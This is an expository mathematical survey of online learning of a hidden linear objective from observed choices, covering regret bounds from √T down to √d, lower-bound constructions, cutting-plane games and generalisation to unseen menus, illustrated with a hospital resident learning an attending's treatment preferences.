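Let K now stand for the largest difference in any single attribute between two actions on the same menu. Bärmann and colleagues prove that with η = √(ln d / T), the average total loss, and therefore the average regret, is at most

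2K√(ln d / T).

The proof starts from the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights. For any fixed c with non-negative weights that sum to one,

sum of ĉ_t·y_t ≤ sum of (c·y_t + η c·|y_t|) + (ln d)/η,

where |y_t| is y_t with its minus signs removed. Now put c = c*. No entry of |y_t| is above 1 and the weights in c* sum to one, so c*·|y_t| is at most 1. Over T rounds this gives

sum of (ĉ_t − c*)·y_t ≤ ηT + (ln d)/η.

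The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, and they add up to 2√(T ln d).

To get back from y_t to x̂_t − x_t, we multiply each term on the left by a factor that varies by round but is at most K. Since no term is negative, the sum grows by a factor of at most K. (This step would fail if terms could be negative. For example, 1 and −1 add up to 0, but multiplying them by 1 and 0.1 gives terms that add up to 0.9.) The sum of the total losses is therefore at most 2K√(T ln d), and dividing by T gives the result.

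For the simulated shoppers with 1,000 goods, K is 1, and the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.17. The average total loss in the simulation was below 0.01, a level the bound would reach only after about 276,000 rounds. This gap is expected because the bound covers the worst possible menus, while the simulation drew its budgets and prices at random.

The bound for gradient descent is much weaker here than the one for multiplicative weights. Two allowed objectives can be √2 apart and two baskets of goods √1,000 apart, so the bound on the average total loss after 1,000 rounds is 2.1, which is uninformative because the total loss of a round can't exceed 2. In general, the bound for gradient descent grows with √d, while the bound for multiplicative weights grows with √(ln d). In practice, the two methods had similar average total losses after 100 rounds, 0.03 with multiplicative weights and 0.03 or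 0.02 with two versions of gradient descent. Unlike multiplicative weights, gradient descent doesn't require the analyst to know the sign of every weight.

The step size for multiplicative weights depends on the number of rounds, T. A learner that doesn't know T can start with a small guess, then double it and restart each time the guessed number of rounds has passed. This worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor.

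### A game without menus

Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which there are no menus or actions. The hidden point c* lies somewhere in the ball of radius one. In each round:

1. The learner names a point p_t.
2. An opponent returns a direction v_t of length one in which c* lies at least as far as p_t does, so that (c* − p_t)·v_t ≥ 0.
3. The learner pays (c* − p_t)·v_t, without seeing the amount.

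The hyperplane through p_t perpendicular to v_t divides the space in two. The learner finds out which side c* is on, and its loss is the distance from the hyperplane to c*.

To use a strategy for this game in the resident's problem, take p_t as the estimate ĉ_t, recommend a best action under it, and return the direction from the recommendation to the agent's choice, v_t = (x_t − x̂_t)/‖x_t − x̂_t‖. Rounds in which the two actions are the same have no regret, and the learner skips them. The direction obeys the rules because the total loss is never negative. The total loss is also exactly ‖x_t − x̂_t‖ times the payment. If actions have length at most one, two of them are at most 2 apart, so

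regret of the round ≤ total loss ≤ 2 × payment.

A strategy whose total loss never exceeds ρ therefore yields a proper learner whose regret is at most 2ρ. In the first round of the worked run, the direction is (−0.71, 0.71) and the strategy's loss is 0.283. Multiplying this by the distance between the actions, 1.414, gives a total loss of 0.4, half of which is regret.

Cai and colleagues point out that one strategy for this game is gradient descent, which moves the point a short way along v_t. The reduction lets someone looking for a better strategy ignore menus and think only about the geometry.

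The direction may depend on the point the learner names, and a strategy has to allow for that. An opponent may choose the menu knowing the estimate, but the direction can also change with the estimate when the menu is fixed. In the example with three treatments, the attending chose drug B. A resident who overrates effectiveness recommends drug A, and the attending's choice minus the recommendation is (−0.4, 0.4). A resident who overrates mildness badly enough recommends waiting, and the difference is (0.3, −0.15). These two directions aren't parallel, although the attending made the same choice from the same menu.

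Gollapudi and colleagues call an opponent with this freedom a *strong* separation oracle. A *weak* oracle must fix the line along which v_t lies before seeing p_t, and can then choose only which way v_t points along it. They find a randomized strategy whose total loss against a weak oracle stays below a polynomial in d, but that guarantee doesn't carry over to the resident's problem. The earlier algorithms for contextual search don't carry over either, because they need to know the direction before they guess.

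### Why classical cutting-plane guarantees fall short

Cutting-plane methods are decades old, and the best known, the ellipsoid method, led to the first efficient algorithms for linear programming. These methods are guaranteed to produce a cut within a small distance δ of the target after a bounded number of queries, which is of order d² ln(1/δ) for the ellipsoid method. But in this game, the learner's loss on every query counts toward its regret, and Gollapudi and colleagues note that a close cut doesn't ensure that later cuts will be close.

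Suppose the first 20 directions all lie along the first axis, and each cut halves the range of values that the first weight can still have. The last of these cuts passes within a few millionths of c*, which more than satisfies a classical guarantee. But the learner knows no more about the second weight than it did at the start. If the next direction lies along the second axis, its loss may be almost 1. The same could happen on the ward if a long run of patients had treatments that differed only in ways the resident already understands, and the next patient's treatments differed in some other way.

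The learner can't get around this by going back to its best query, because it never sees its losses and so can't tell which query that was. Cai and colleagues make the same point about minimising a convex function, where classical methods guarantee only that one of the queries is good, and finding it requires the function's values. Even a query that was close to one cut may be far from the next, as the second axis shows. The better strategies for this game control the sum of the losses directly, which requires new arguments.

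### What a small average leaves open

A bound on average regret is compatible with rare large losses. Bärmann and colleagues use Markov's inequality to limit how common they can be. If some non-negative numbers have an average of B, then at most a fraction B/a of them can be as large as a. Applied to multiplicative weights, this means that after

T ≥ ln d · (2K(1 − p)/(pε))²

rounds, the regret was ε/(1 − p) or more in at most a fraction p of them.

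With ten attributes, K = 1, p = 5% and ε = 0.1, the condition requires about 332,500 rounds. The learner may then have lost 0.105 or more in up to 16,600 of them. The inequality doesn't limit when the losses occur or how large each one is. The bound on total regret at that point is about 1,750, so the learner could make more than 330,000 perfect recommendations and then lose 1 in each of the next 1,750 rounds. A low average over the resident's career therefore gives little assurance about the patients treated this year.

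One can say more if mistakes are never cheap. Suppose that every recommendation that differs from the agent's choice costs at least Δ. The number of such recommendations is then at most

2K√(T ln d)/Δ,

so they make up a vanishing share of the rounds. (Bärmann and colleagues print Δ under the square root, but their argument gives the bound with Δ outside it.) The condition holds for yes-or-no decisions if the best choice is always unique and the utilities are whole numbers before rescaling, but Δ may be as small as one divided by their sum. For 1,000 goods with an average utility of 500, the bound allows 83 million mistakes in the first 1,000 rounds. It becomes informative only after trillions of rounds.

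Total regret may also keep growing under a √T bound, even as the average shrinks. A fixed limit on the total would be much stronger. If a resident's total loss could never exceed 40, a loss of 0.1 or more could happen at most 400 times, no matter how many patients they saw.

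## How small can total regret be made?

A proper learner can keep its total regret below 13√d, where d is the number of attributes, no matter how many rounds there are. For a resident who weighs ten attributes, that bound is about 40. The 4√T bound for gradient descent passes 40 after 100 patients and keeps rising.

Between 2017 and October 2026, researchers lowered the bound on total regret from order √T to order √d. No learner can do better than order √d, so only the constant factor can still be improved.

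### Why √T was too pessimistic

No online method can guarantee regret of smaller order than √T for general linear losses. But Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that learning an objective from observed choices has extra structure, because the observed action is optimal for the same c* that defines the regret.

The cutting-plane game shows how much this can help. With one attribute, c* is a number between −1 and 1, and the learner finds out in each round whether c* lies above or below its guess. A learner that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range loses at most 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, so it never loses more than 2 in total.

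With more attributes, halving the set of possible objectives may not halve the next loss, as the earlier example with two axes showed. The first improvements on √T therefore came from counting the cuts needed to make the set thin in every direction. Besbes and colleagues used the circumcenter as the estimate and obtained a bound of order d⁴ ln T.

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d ln T. They take the set of objectives that fit all the choices so far, widen it by 1/T in every direction, and use its centroid (the centre of mass) as the estimate. Any cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each cut therefore removes a fixed share of the set, unless the set is already about as thin as 1/T in that direction, in which case the regret is tiny. The widened set always contains a ball of radius 1/T, whose volume is 1/T^d times that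 of the unit ball, so only about d ln T cuts can remove a fixed share, and each of those adds at most a constant to the total regret.

Each recommendation takes a lot of computation because the set has one constraint for each round so far. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that each round takes at least d⁵T³ operations. With ten attributes and 1,000 rounds, that is at least 10¹⁴ operations for a single recommendation.

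Their own method, the *online Newton step*, keeps a d × d matrix instead of a set. Let q_t = (ĉ_t − c*)·(x̂_t − x_t) be the total loss of round t, and let B be the largest value it can take. For any positive η up to 1/(5B), standard theory guarantees that

sum of (η q_t − η² q_t²) ≤ C d ln T

for some constant C. In ordinary online learning, some of the q_t may be negative. They can then cancel in the first term while their squares keep adding up, so the inequality need not limit the sum of the q_t. Here q_t is never negative, which means that q_t² ≤ B q_t. With η = 1/(5B), the left side is at least 4/(25B) times the sum of the q_t. The total loss, and with it the regret, is therefore at most of order B d ln T. The work per round is about d² operations plus a projection, however large T is.

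### Bounds that hold for ever

Gollapudi and colleagues also found the first regret bound that does not depend on T. They used the centre of the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of consistent objectives. Their bound is exp(O(d ln d)). Even if the hidden constant is 1, this is d^d, or ten billion for ten attributes. With the same ten attributes, d ln T is only about 207 after a billion rounds, so the bound that grows with T is smaller for any realistic T. They left open whether a bound independent of T could be polynomial in d.

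Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (August 2026) settled this with a bound of order d. As Cai and colleagues describe the method, the learner sets up tests at accuracies of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each of which accepts or rejects an action. It plays the action with the largest weighted vote, then drops the tests that reject the agent's choice. The learner is improper, since the action it plays may not be the best one under any single set of weights. The number of tests is T to a power of order d, so the method is too slow for all but the smallest problems.

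In September, Cai and colleagues achieved regret of order d with a proper learner that needs only about d² operations per round, and Sakaue then achieved order √d with the randomised, improper learner mentioned earlier, which compares options in pairs. Sakaue's learner keeps matrices of scores at a series of accuracies and chooses probabilities under which no option on the menu scores better than the random recommendation. Coarse comparisons need few scores and fine ones add little regret, so the largest contribution to regret comes at an accuracy of about 1/√d, where it is of order √d.

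Sakaue's proof settled the rate but gave no practical method. Its constant is 2²¹, which he did not try to optimise. For ten attributes the bound is 6.6 million, and since each round adds at most 2, total regret could not exceed that in the first three million rounds anyway. He also had no polynomial bound on the running time and asked whether one was possible. In October, Gupta and colleagues showed that it was, with a learner that is also proper and deterministic.

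| Learner | Order of total regret | Proper? | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | Yes | d |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ ln T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, centroid | d ln T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, John ellipsoid | exp(O(d ln d)) | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d ln T | Yes | d² and a projection |
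| Dewasurendra | d | No | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | Yes | d² |
| Sakaue | √d | No | No proved polynomial bound |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | Yes | d² ln T on average |

The work for the proper learners excludes finding the best action under the current estimate, which each does once per round. The last row is for a version that skips unimportant updates, which barely increases regret.

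### A record of explored directions

Cai and colleagues work in the cutting-plane game, where the learner names a point p_t, receives a direction v_t of length one and loses r_t = (c* − p_t)·v_t. Regret is at most twice the sum of these losses. Their learner keeps a d × d matrix H_t, the *metric*, as a record of the directions it has explored. For a direction u of length one, u·H_t u is 1 if the learner has received nothing along u, and it grows as directions close to u come up. The learner starts with p_1 = 0 and the identity matrix as H_1, and each round goes as follows:

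1. Name p_t and receive v_t.
2. Compute s_t = √(v_t·H_t⁻¹v_t). This is 1 for a completely new direction and close to zero for a well-explored one.
3. Stretch the metric along v_t, by adding (τ/s_t)·v_t v_tᵀ to H_t.
4. Move the point by α H_{t+1}⁻¹v_t.

The constants are τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3·d), for objectives of length at most one. The learner makes smaller corrections in directions it already knows more about. For example, if a long run of similar patients has raised the metric to 9 along the first attribute and left it at 1 along the second, a further step along the first is about a ninth as long as a step along the second.

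The proof follows the squared distance from p_t to c*, measured in the current metric: D_t² = (p_t − c*)·H_t(p_t − c*). Three things change it in each round:

- Moving along v_t lowers it by 2α r_t.
- Stretching the metric makes the gap along v_t count for more, which adds (τ/s_t)·r_t². With these constants, that is at most α r_t.
- The length of the step itself adds at most α² s_t².

So D_t² falls by at least α r_t − α² s_t². It starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, which gives

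α · (sum of r_t) ≤ 1 + α² · (sum of s_t²).

It remains to bound the sum of the s_t². Earlier proofs used the logarithm of the determinant of H_t, which equals the sum of ln λ over the eigenvalues λ of H_t (the factors by which H_t stretches space along its d main axes). That sum has no upper limit and can grow like d ln T. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of H_t^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√λ. It starts at d, because every eigenvalue starts at 1, and it can't fall below zero. Each round lowers it by at least τ s_t²/4, so the sum of the s_t² can't exceed 4d/τ = 24d².

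Putting this into the inequality gives α · (sum of r_t) ≤ 1 + 2 = 3. The losses therefore add up to at most 6√3·d, and the regret is at most 12√3·d, or about 21d.

The argument also needs the division by s_t in step 3, which Cai and colleagues call self-normalisation. With one attribute, the metric is a single number h, and s_t² = 1/h. A plain update adds τ to h in each round, while the self-normalised update adds τ√h. These are the sums of s_t² for τ = 1:

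| Rounds | Plain update | Self-normalised update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 2.81 |

With the plain update, h grows in proportion to t, and the sum of 1/t grows like ln T. With the self-normalised update, h grows like t², and the sum of 1/t² converges.

### Taking stretches back

This learner cannot guarantee total regret below order d. Suppose c* = (1, 0, …, 0) and every direction the learner receives is also (1, 0, …, 0). The learner moves by at most α, about 0.29/d, in each round, so it needs about 1.7d rounds to get halfway to c* and incurs regret of at least 1/2 in each of them. Longer steps would require heavier stretches to keep the sum of the α² s_t² bounded. But a stretch also increases the distance to c*, and nothing undoes it later, so Cai and colleagues have to keep stretches light.

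Gupta and colleagues let the learner undo its stretches of the metric. Their steps use α = 1/(3√d), and each stretch along v_t has weight γ_t = 1/(8s_t²), far more than before. If the stretches were permanent, the learner would stall. In the example with a single repeated direction, each stretch multiplies the metric along that direction by 9/8, so each step is 8/9 as long as the last, and the steps together cover at most 9α = 3/√d. With 100 attributes that is 0.3, so the learner would stop 0.7 short of c* and lose at least 0.7 in every round from then on.

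To prevent this, the learner attaches a slab to each stretch, the set of all points within 4α s_t² of p_{t+1}, measured along v_t. When a later move brings the estimate to the edge of the slab, the learner removes the stretch from the metric and finishes the move in the direction given by the new metric. The slab only determines how long the stretch stays in the metric. It does not mark where c* might be, and the learner never rules out any point.

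The removal refunds most of what the stretch cost. Suppose c* is a distance a ahead of the estimate along v_t when the learner makes the stretch. This adds γ_t a² to the squared distance. If the estimate has moved forward by m when the learner removes the stretch, the removal takes off γ_t(a − m)². The net cost is

γ_t a² − γ_t(a − m)² = 2γ_t m a − γ_t m².

The a² has cancelled. At the edge of the slab, m = 4α s_t², so the first term on the right is αa. That is at most α r_t, half of the 2α r_t that the step gained. The second term is 2α² s_t², more than enough to cover the α² s_t² for the step's length. (The estimate may also leave the slab on the other side, and the proof covers that case too.)

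Only the stretches still in force at the end are left to pay for. The trace of the inverse metric built from those stretches alone starts at d and can't go below zero, and this limits the sum of their s_t² to 9d. Altogether,

(sum of r_t)/(3√d) + ‖p_{T+1} − c*‖² ≤ 17/8.

The losses therefore add up to at most 6.375√d, and the regret is at most 12.75√d. After about ten rounds per attribute, this regret bound is smaller than the 4√T bound for gradient descent.

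AI systems found both proofs. Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced Cai and colleagues' main result from a single prompt. Colosseum, built on Gemini 4, produced Gupta and colleagues' proof from start to finish. The human authors checked the proofs and worked on the presentation. The proof checker Lean has verified all the results in the second paper.

A month later, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the removal of stretches to online convex optimization in general. On the unit ball the rate is still √d, but it can be lower for other sets of objectives. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the regret is of order G ln(d + 1), where G is the largest distance between two actions on a menu. For 1,000 goods, ln(d + 1) is about 7 and √d is about 32, though the constant factors may differ.

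### Why no learner can beat √d

The short proof adapts a construction by Sakaue and colleagues. The menu in round i is {e_i, −e_i}, for i = 1, …, d, where e_i is the action with 1 in attribute i and 0 in all the others. A fair coin flip for each weight in c* decides whether it is 1/√d or −1/√d, so c* has length one.

In round i, the agent takes e_i if the i-th weight is positive and −e_i if it is negative. The first i − 1 rounds give no information about that sign, so any recommendation, random or not, is wrong with probability 1/2. A wrong recommendation adds 2/√d to the regret. The expected regret is therefore 1/√d per round and √d over the d rounds, and later rounds can't reduce it. Since √d is the average over all sign patterns, the learner's expected regret is at least √d for at least one pattern.

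A deterministic learner does worse, because an opponent can predict its recommendations and choose each sign to make them wrong. Its regret is then 2√d, so Gupta and colleagues' bound of 12.75√d is within a factor of 6.4 of the best that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

The lower bound would still hold if the learner found out its regret after every round. In this example the learner already knows the sizes of the weights, and the loss in one round reveals nothing about the next sign. Cai and colleagues show that in the cutting-plane game with revealed losses, the best possible guarantee is exactly √d. Each round then gives the exact value of c*·v_t, which is an equation rather than an inequality, and the learner chooses the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations so far. At most d rounds can have a loss, because each such round adds an independent equation. The squared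 losses add up to at most 1, so the losses themselves add up to at most √d. Gupta and colleagues' learner gets within a factor of 6.4 of this without seeing any losses, so hiding the regret worsens the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor in this game.

Several papers, including Sakaue and colleagues' own, give the lower bound as order d instead of √d. The two bounds agree once they are put on the same scale. If the weights in the proof are 1 and −1, c* has length √d, each mistake adds 2 to the regret, and the expected regret is d. Dewasurendra uses this scale, which also makes Gupta and colleagues' upper bound √d times as large, just under 13d. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, require only that the regret in each round be at most a constant, which also allows d mistakes of constant size.

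### Which losses can stay finite

Gupta and colleagues' inequality limits total regret over any number of rounds, but it limits the error in the weights only very loosely. The estimate starts at zero, so its distance from c* is at most 1. The inequality limits the squared distance at any later time to 17/8, which allows a distance of about 1.46, so the estimate could end up further from c* than it started.

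Rearranging the inequality shows when the guarantee improves:

‖p_{T+1} − c*‖² ≤ 17/8 − (sum of r_t)/(3√d).

The bound on the parameter error tightens only when the learner makes mistakes, so a resident who makes none has no guarantee that the learned weights are close to the true ones. A better proof couldn't provide one, because choices from some menus don't determine the weights, whatever the learner does.

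No learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes on arbitrary menus, even with two attributes. Suppose c* has length one and points somewhere between 0° and 90°. In each round, the menu contains two actions of length 1/2 that point in opposite directions, at right angles to the middle of the range still possible for c*. The agent takes the action that a deterministic learner does not recommend. Each choice halves the range, and some c* is consistent with all the choices, however many rounds there are.

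The learner is wrong in every round, and the two actions are always a distance of 1 apart. The action-prediction loss and the count of mismatched actions are both T after T rounds. But c* is at most 45° from the middle direction in the first round, 22.5° in the second and 11.25° in the third, so the regret is at most 0.71, then 0.38, then 0.20. The total never reaches 1.5. (A randomised learner would be wrong half the time on average if c* were drawn at random.)

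A learner judged by whether its weights or actions match the agent's can fail forever on menus where the mismatch barely reduces the agent's utility. Total regret and accumulated suboptimality loss both have finite limits on every sequence of menus, because the proofs bound the total loss, which includes both.

### Menus on which mistakes run out

The example depends on options that come closer and closer to a tie. If something prevents this, the number of mistakes can be finite as well.

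One such assumption is the gap condition of Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, under which every other option is worse for the agent than its choice by at least Δ times the distance between them. They proved a regret bound of order 1/Δ² that does not depend on T. If the learner knows Δ, the equation for gradient descent in the previous section gives a simple bound. With a step size of Δ/2, the term that pushes the estimate away from c* is at most half as large as the term that pulls it closer. Each round then lowers the squared distance to c* by at least Δ/2 times the total loss. If the learner starts at zero, the initial squared distance is at most 1, so its regret is at most 2/Δ. For the clear-cut menu used earlier, where Δ is 0.14, this is about 14, slightly better than the 18 that Gupta and colleagues guarantee for two attributes. For the near-tie menu, the bound is more than 300.

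The other is the condition from the end of the previous section, that every mistake adds at least some fixed Δ to the regret. Bärmann and colleagues call such menus Δ-stable. The number of mistakes is then at most the regret bound divided by Δ. With Gupta and colleagues' bound, this limit is 13√d/Δ, which stays fixed as T grows, whereas the earlier limit grew with √T. For the simulated shoppers with 1,000 goods, it can still be as high as 3.2 billion mistakes, after allowing for the larger distances between baskets.

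Both conditions depend on c*, so the learner can't check them. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* replaces them with a condition mostly on the menus. Attributes must take whole-number values within fixed ranges, and the agent must always have a single best action. Two actions can then differ in only finitely many ways, so near-ties can't get arbitrarily close. Even if some choices are best under c* by only a tiny margin, another set of weights explains all the same choices with a margin of at least γ, where γ has a lower limit that depends only on the number of attributes and their ranges. Each correction moves the estimate some way towards those weights, so the corrections must eventually stop.

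With ten yes-or-no attributes and weights of length at most one, that lower limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The online Newton step then has a regret of at most about 2,400 and makes at most 39 billion mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' analysis limits the regret on the same menus to 64 but doesn't directly limit the number of mistakes.

Oki and Sakaue get much smaller total regret on menus that allow swaps. Suppose the attending orders exactly three of ten possible tests, and the value of an order is the sum of the values of its tests. Any order that isn't the best can be improved by replacing one of its tests with another, so the best order depends only on how the ten tests rank by value. The same is true of all *M-convex* menus. Suppose one action on such a menu has more of some item than a second action does. Then there is another item, of which the first action has less, such that the first action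 can trade one unit of the former item for one unit of the latter, the second can make the reverse trade, and both resulting actions are on the menu. Examples include choosing a fixed number of items and choosing the links that connect a network without loops.

A learner for such menus can keep a list of attribute pairs in which i ranks above j. After each choice, it adds every pair in which the agent could have swapped i for j and didn't. It then recommends the best action under any weights that are consistent with the list and contain no ties. Whenever it makes a mistake, the agent's choice adds at least one new pair to the list. With d attributes there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the learner makes at most 45 mistakes with ten attributes and at most 4,950 with 100.

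Oki and Sakaue improve on this by taking the centroid of all the weights between 0 and 1 that respect the list. Each mistake then removes at least 37% of the remaining volume. Weights with the same ranking as c* always remain, and they make up 1/d! of the starting volume because each of the d! rankings has an equal share. This limits the number of mistakes to order d ln d, with a limit of about 33 for ten attributes and 790 for 100. Computing the centroid exactly is intractable in general, but random sampling can approximate it in polynomial time.

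## How well will a learned objective do on menus it has not seen?

The strongest objection to scoring a learner by regret is that the score covers only the menus that have come up. Suppose c* = (0, 1) and, as in Bärmann and colleagues' two-attribute example, every option so far has had a first attribute of zero. A learner with the estimate (0.9, 0.1) has had no regret. If the next menu is {(1, 0), (0, 0.5)}, the estimate gives the options values of 0.9 and 0.05, so the learner recommends (1, 0), which is worth nothing to the agent. The agent takes (0, 0.5), and the regret is 0.5.

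This isn't so bad if the learner sees the agent's choice. It then learns that c₂ ≥ 2c₁, and bounds on total regret, such as Gupta and colleagues', hold even if the menus suddenly change.

The objection is much more serious once feedback stops. Suppose the resident finishes training, moves to another hospital and treats patients there using the weights learned in training. Nobody corrects those weights any more, so the same error can cause a loss with every new patient. How large the losses can be depends on which new menus can appear.

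### If the next menu could be anything

Besbes and colleagues calculate the largest possible regret in one round, allowing any menu whose options are at most 1 apart and fixing the length of c* at 1. If θ is the angle between the estimate and c*, this worst-case regret is exactly sin θ when θ is below 90°, and 1 otherwise.

Let δ = x − x̂ be the difference between the agent's choice and the recommendation, so that the regret is c*·δ. The learner recommended x̂, so ĉ·δ can't be positive. An opponent therefore looks for the δ of length at most 1 that makes c*·δ as large as possible while keeping ĉ·δ ≤ 0. If θ is 90° or more, δ = c* qualifies, and the regret is 1. If θ is smaller, the opponent's best δ is at right angles to ĉ and as close to c* as possible. The angle between δ and c* is then 90° − θ, so the regret is cos(90° − θ) = sin θ. Two options that differ by this δ tie under the estimate,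 so a tiny change to one of them can make the learner prefer the wrong one.

The estimate (0.9, 0.1) is 83.7° from (0, 1), so its worst regret is 0.994. The menu {(0.12, 0), (0, 0.99)} comes close to that. Its options have values 0.108 and 0.099 under the estimate, so the learner recommends the first and loses 0.99. (If actions may have any length up to one, as in the usual convention, two of them can be 2 apart and all these figures double.)

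When any menu is possible, the angle between ĉ and c* determines worst-case regret exactly, though it is a poor guide to regret on the menus that occur. A guarantee for unrestricted menus therefore requires a bound on this angle.

This also explains why rescaling mildness changed whether the resident's or the colleague's estimate had the smaller angle. "At most 1 apart" depends on the units of the attributes, so each ranking is correct for the worst case over a different collection of menus.

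### The best estimate for a single round

The learner doesn't know the angle between its estimate and c*, but if it uses the circumcenter of the consistent set as its estimate, that angle is at most the uncertainty angle α. No other estimate guarantees a smaller bound. Besbes and colleagues conclude that recommending the best action under the circumcenter keeps regret on the next menu to at most sin α, or at most 1 if α is 90° or more.

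In the two-menu example, the consistent objectives point between 45° and 63.4°. The circumcenter is at 54.2°, the uncertainty angle is 9.2°, and its worst regret is 0.16. An estimate on the edge of the range, such as (0.7, 0.7), would raise the worst regret to 0.32. The true direction is 53.1°, so the circumcenter would lose at most 0.02 on such menus, but the resident can't know that.

No learner can guarantee a loss below 0.16 here, even if it sees the menu before deciding. On the menu {(0.811, 0), (0, 0.585)}, the two options tie under the circumcenter. The first option is better by 0.16 if the true objective is at 45°, and the second is better by the same amount if it is at 63.4°. Both objectives are consistent with the observed choices, so the learner could lose 0.16 whichever option it recommends. Besbes and colleagues use the same construction in their general proof for round cones.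 That proof doesn't show that sin α is the best possible guarantee for consistent sets of every shape.

If the options have a third attribute that was the same for every option within each past menu, the uncertainty angle rises to 90° and the worst regret to 1. On the menu {(0, 0, 0.5), (0, 0, −0.5)}, for example, either recommendation could lose almost 1, because the past choices fit objectives that depend almost entirely on the third attribute, with either sign.

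The opening example is just as bad. Choices among options on the second axis show only that c₂ isn't negative, which leaves a range of 180°. The circumcenter is then (0, 1), which happens to be the true objective, so it causes no regret. But the learner would have the same data if c* were nearly (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so it can't guarantee a regret below 1. If both weights were known to be nonnegative, the range would shrink to 90° and the worst regret to 0.71.

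### Why repeating the best one-round rule can fail

An obvious plan for many rounds is to recompute the circumcenter after each choice and use it for the next menu. Besbes and colleagues call this the *greedy circumcenter policy* and prove that its total regret can grow in proportion to T.

Their counterexample has three attributes. In one version, c* points along (1, 1, 0), and the learner knows at the start that c* is in the cone with edges (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 0). Cutting the cone where the first weight is 1 gives a right-angled triangle. The circumcenter is the direction (1, 0, 0), which passes through the middle of the triangle's longest side. It is 45° from all three edges of the cone but lies on the boundary of the consistent set.

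In round t, the opponent offers a choice between doing nothing, (0, 0, 0), and an action in the direction (ε_t, −1, 0), scaled to length one. The small numbers ε_t increase from round to round. Under the current circumcenter, (1, ε_{t−1}, 0), the action is slightly better than doing nothing, so the learner recommends it. Under c*, it is much worse. The agent does nothing, and the learner finds out that c₂ ≥ ε_t c₁. That removes only a thin strip along the longest side of the triangle, and the new circumcenter, (1, ε_t, 0), is again in the middle of the longest side. This is how a run of 1,000 rounds goes if ε_t = t/2,000:

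| Round | Uncertainty angle before the round | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 250 | 41° | 0.61 |
| 500 | 36° | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 24° | 0.32 |

The total is about 513. On the same menus, gradient descent would have a regret of at most 126, and Gupta and colleagues' learner at most 22. The opponent can also continue this forever by making the increases in ε_t so small that their sum never exceeds 0.5. The regret then never drops below 0.31.

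In every round, the regret is within the limit that the circumcenter guarantees. But the limit hardly improves, because a large mistake can reveal almost nothing when the estimate is on the boundary of the consistent set. An opponent can't force such a mistake if the estimate is well inside the set. Any choice that contradicts the estimate adds an inequality that excludes it, so the inequality must also remove a substantial part of the set around it.

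Besbes and colleagues repair the rule by enclosing the consistent set in a larger cone with an elliptical cross-section and using the cone's axis as the estimate. The axis is always in the interior, so the opponent can't cause regret without revealing information. They call this "inverse exploration" because the learner induces the opponent to reveal information instead of choosing what to explore. To keep the cone from becoming too thin in some directions, the learner also ignores choices that could have caused only very little regret.

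Minimising the worst-case angle and minimising total regret are therefore different goals.

### If the new menus resemble the old ones

Hospitals don't usually choose patients to make a former resident perform badly. A less pessimistic assumption is that every menu, past or future, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An argument called *online-to-batch conversion* then lets us infer something about regret on future menus from regret on past ones.

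The learner fixes ĉ_t before it sees menu X_t, so that menu is as new to ĉ_t as any menu drawn later. The expected regret of ĉ_t on a future menu is therefore the same as its expected regret in round t. If the resident picks one of the T estimates at random and uses it from then on,

expected regret per new menu = expected total regret over the T rounds, divided by T.

*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) states the argument in this form, which holds for any loss, convex or not. With Gupta and colleagues' learner, the right-hand side is below 13√d/T. For ten attributes, that is about 0.04 after 1,000 patients and 0.004 after 10,000. The bound is on the average over possible training records and over the random pick, so an unlucky resident may do worse.

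Averaging all the estimates, instead of picking one at random, gives a bound on the suboptimality loss but not on regret. The suboptimality loss is convex, so the loss of the averaged estimate is at most the average of the estimates' losses. Regret isn't convex, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Bärmann and colleagues' theorem bounds the averaged estimate's expected suboptimality loss at a rate of 1/√T. Sakaue and colleagues improve this bound to (ln T)/T when the agent always chooses optimally.

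The difference can be large. Suppose c* = (0.6, 0.8), the menu is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and nine of ten estimates equal (0.7, 0.714) while the tenth equals (1, 0). The nine rank the two options correctly by a margin of only 0.014, and the tenth ranks them incorrectly by a margin of 1.

| | Suboptimality loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick, on average | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Average estimate, (0.73, 0.643) | 0.087 | 0.2 |

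Averaging the ten estimates slightly lowers the suboptimality loss, as convexity implies, but makes the regret ten times as large because the one bad estimate outweighs the nine good ones.

### Freezing the objective after 100 rounds

Bärmann and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their simulation with 1,000 goods. They trained the multiplicative weights algorithm for 100 rounds, then stopped all updates and used what it had learned to predict the purchases in the remaining 900. They compared three ways of choosing the frozen objective:

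- The last estimate, ĉ₁₀₀, led to purchases about as good as those under the true objective throughout the 900 rounds.
- The average of all 100 estimates did much worse.
- The estimate with the lowest regret in its own round did about as well as the last one. Many estimates had no regret in their own rounds, so Bärmann and colleagues averaged those.

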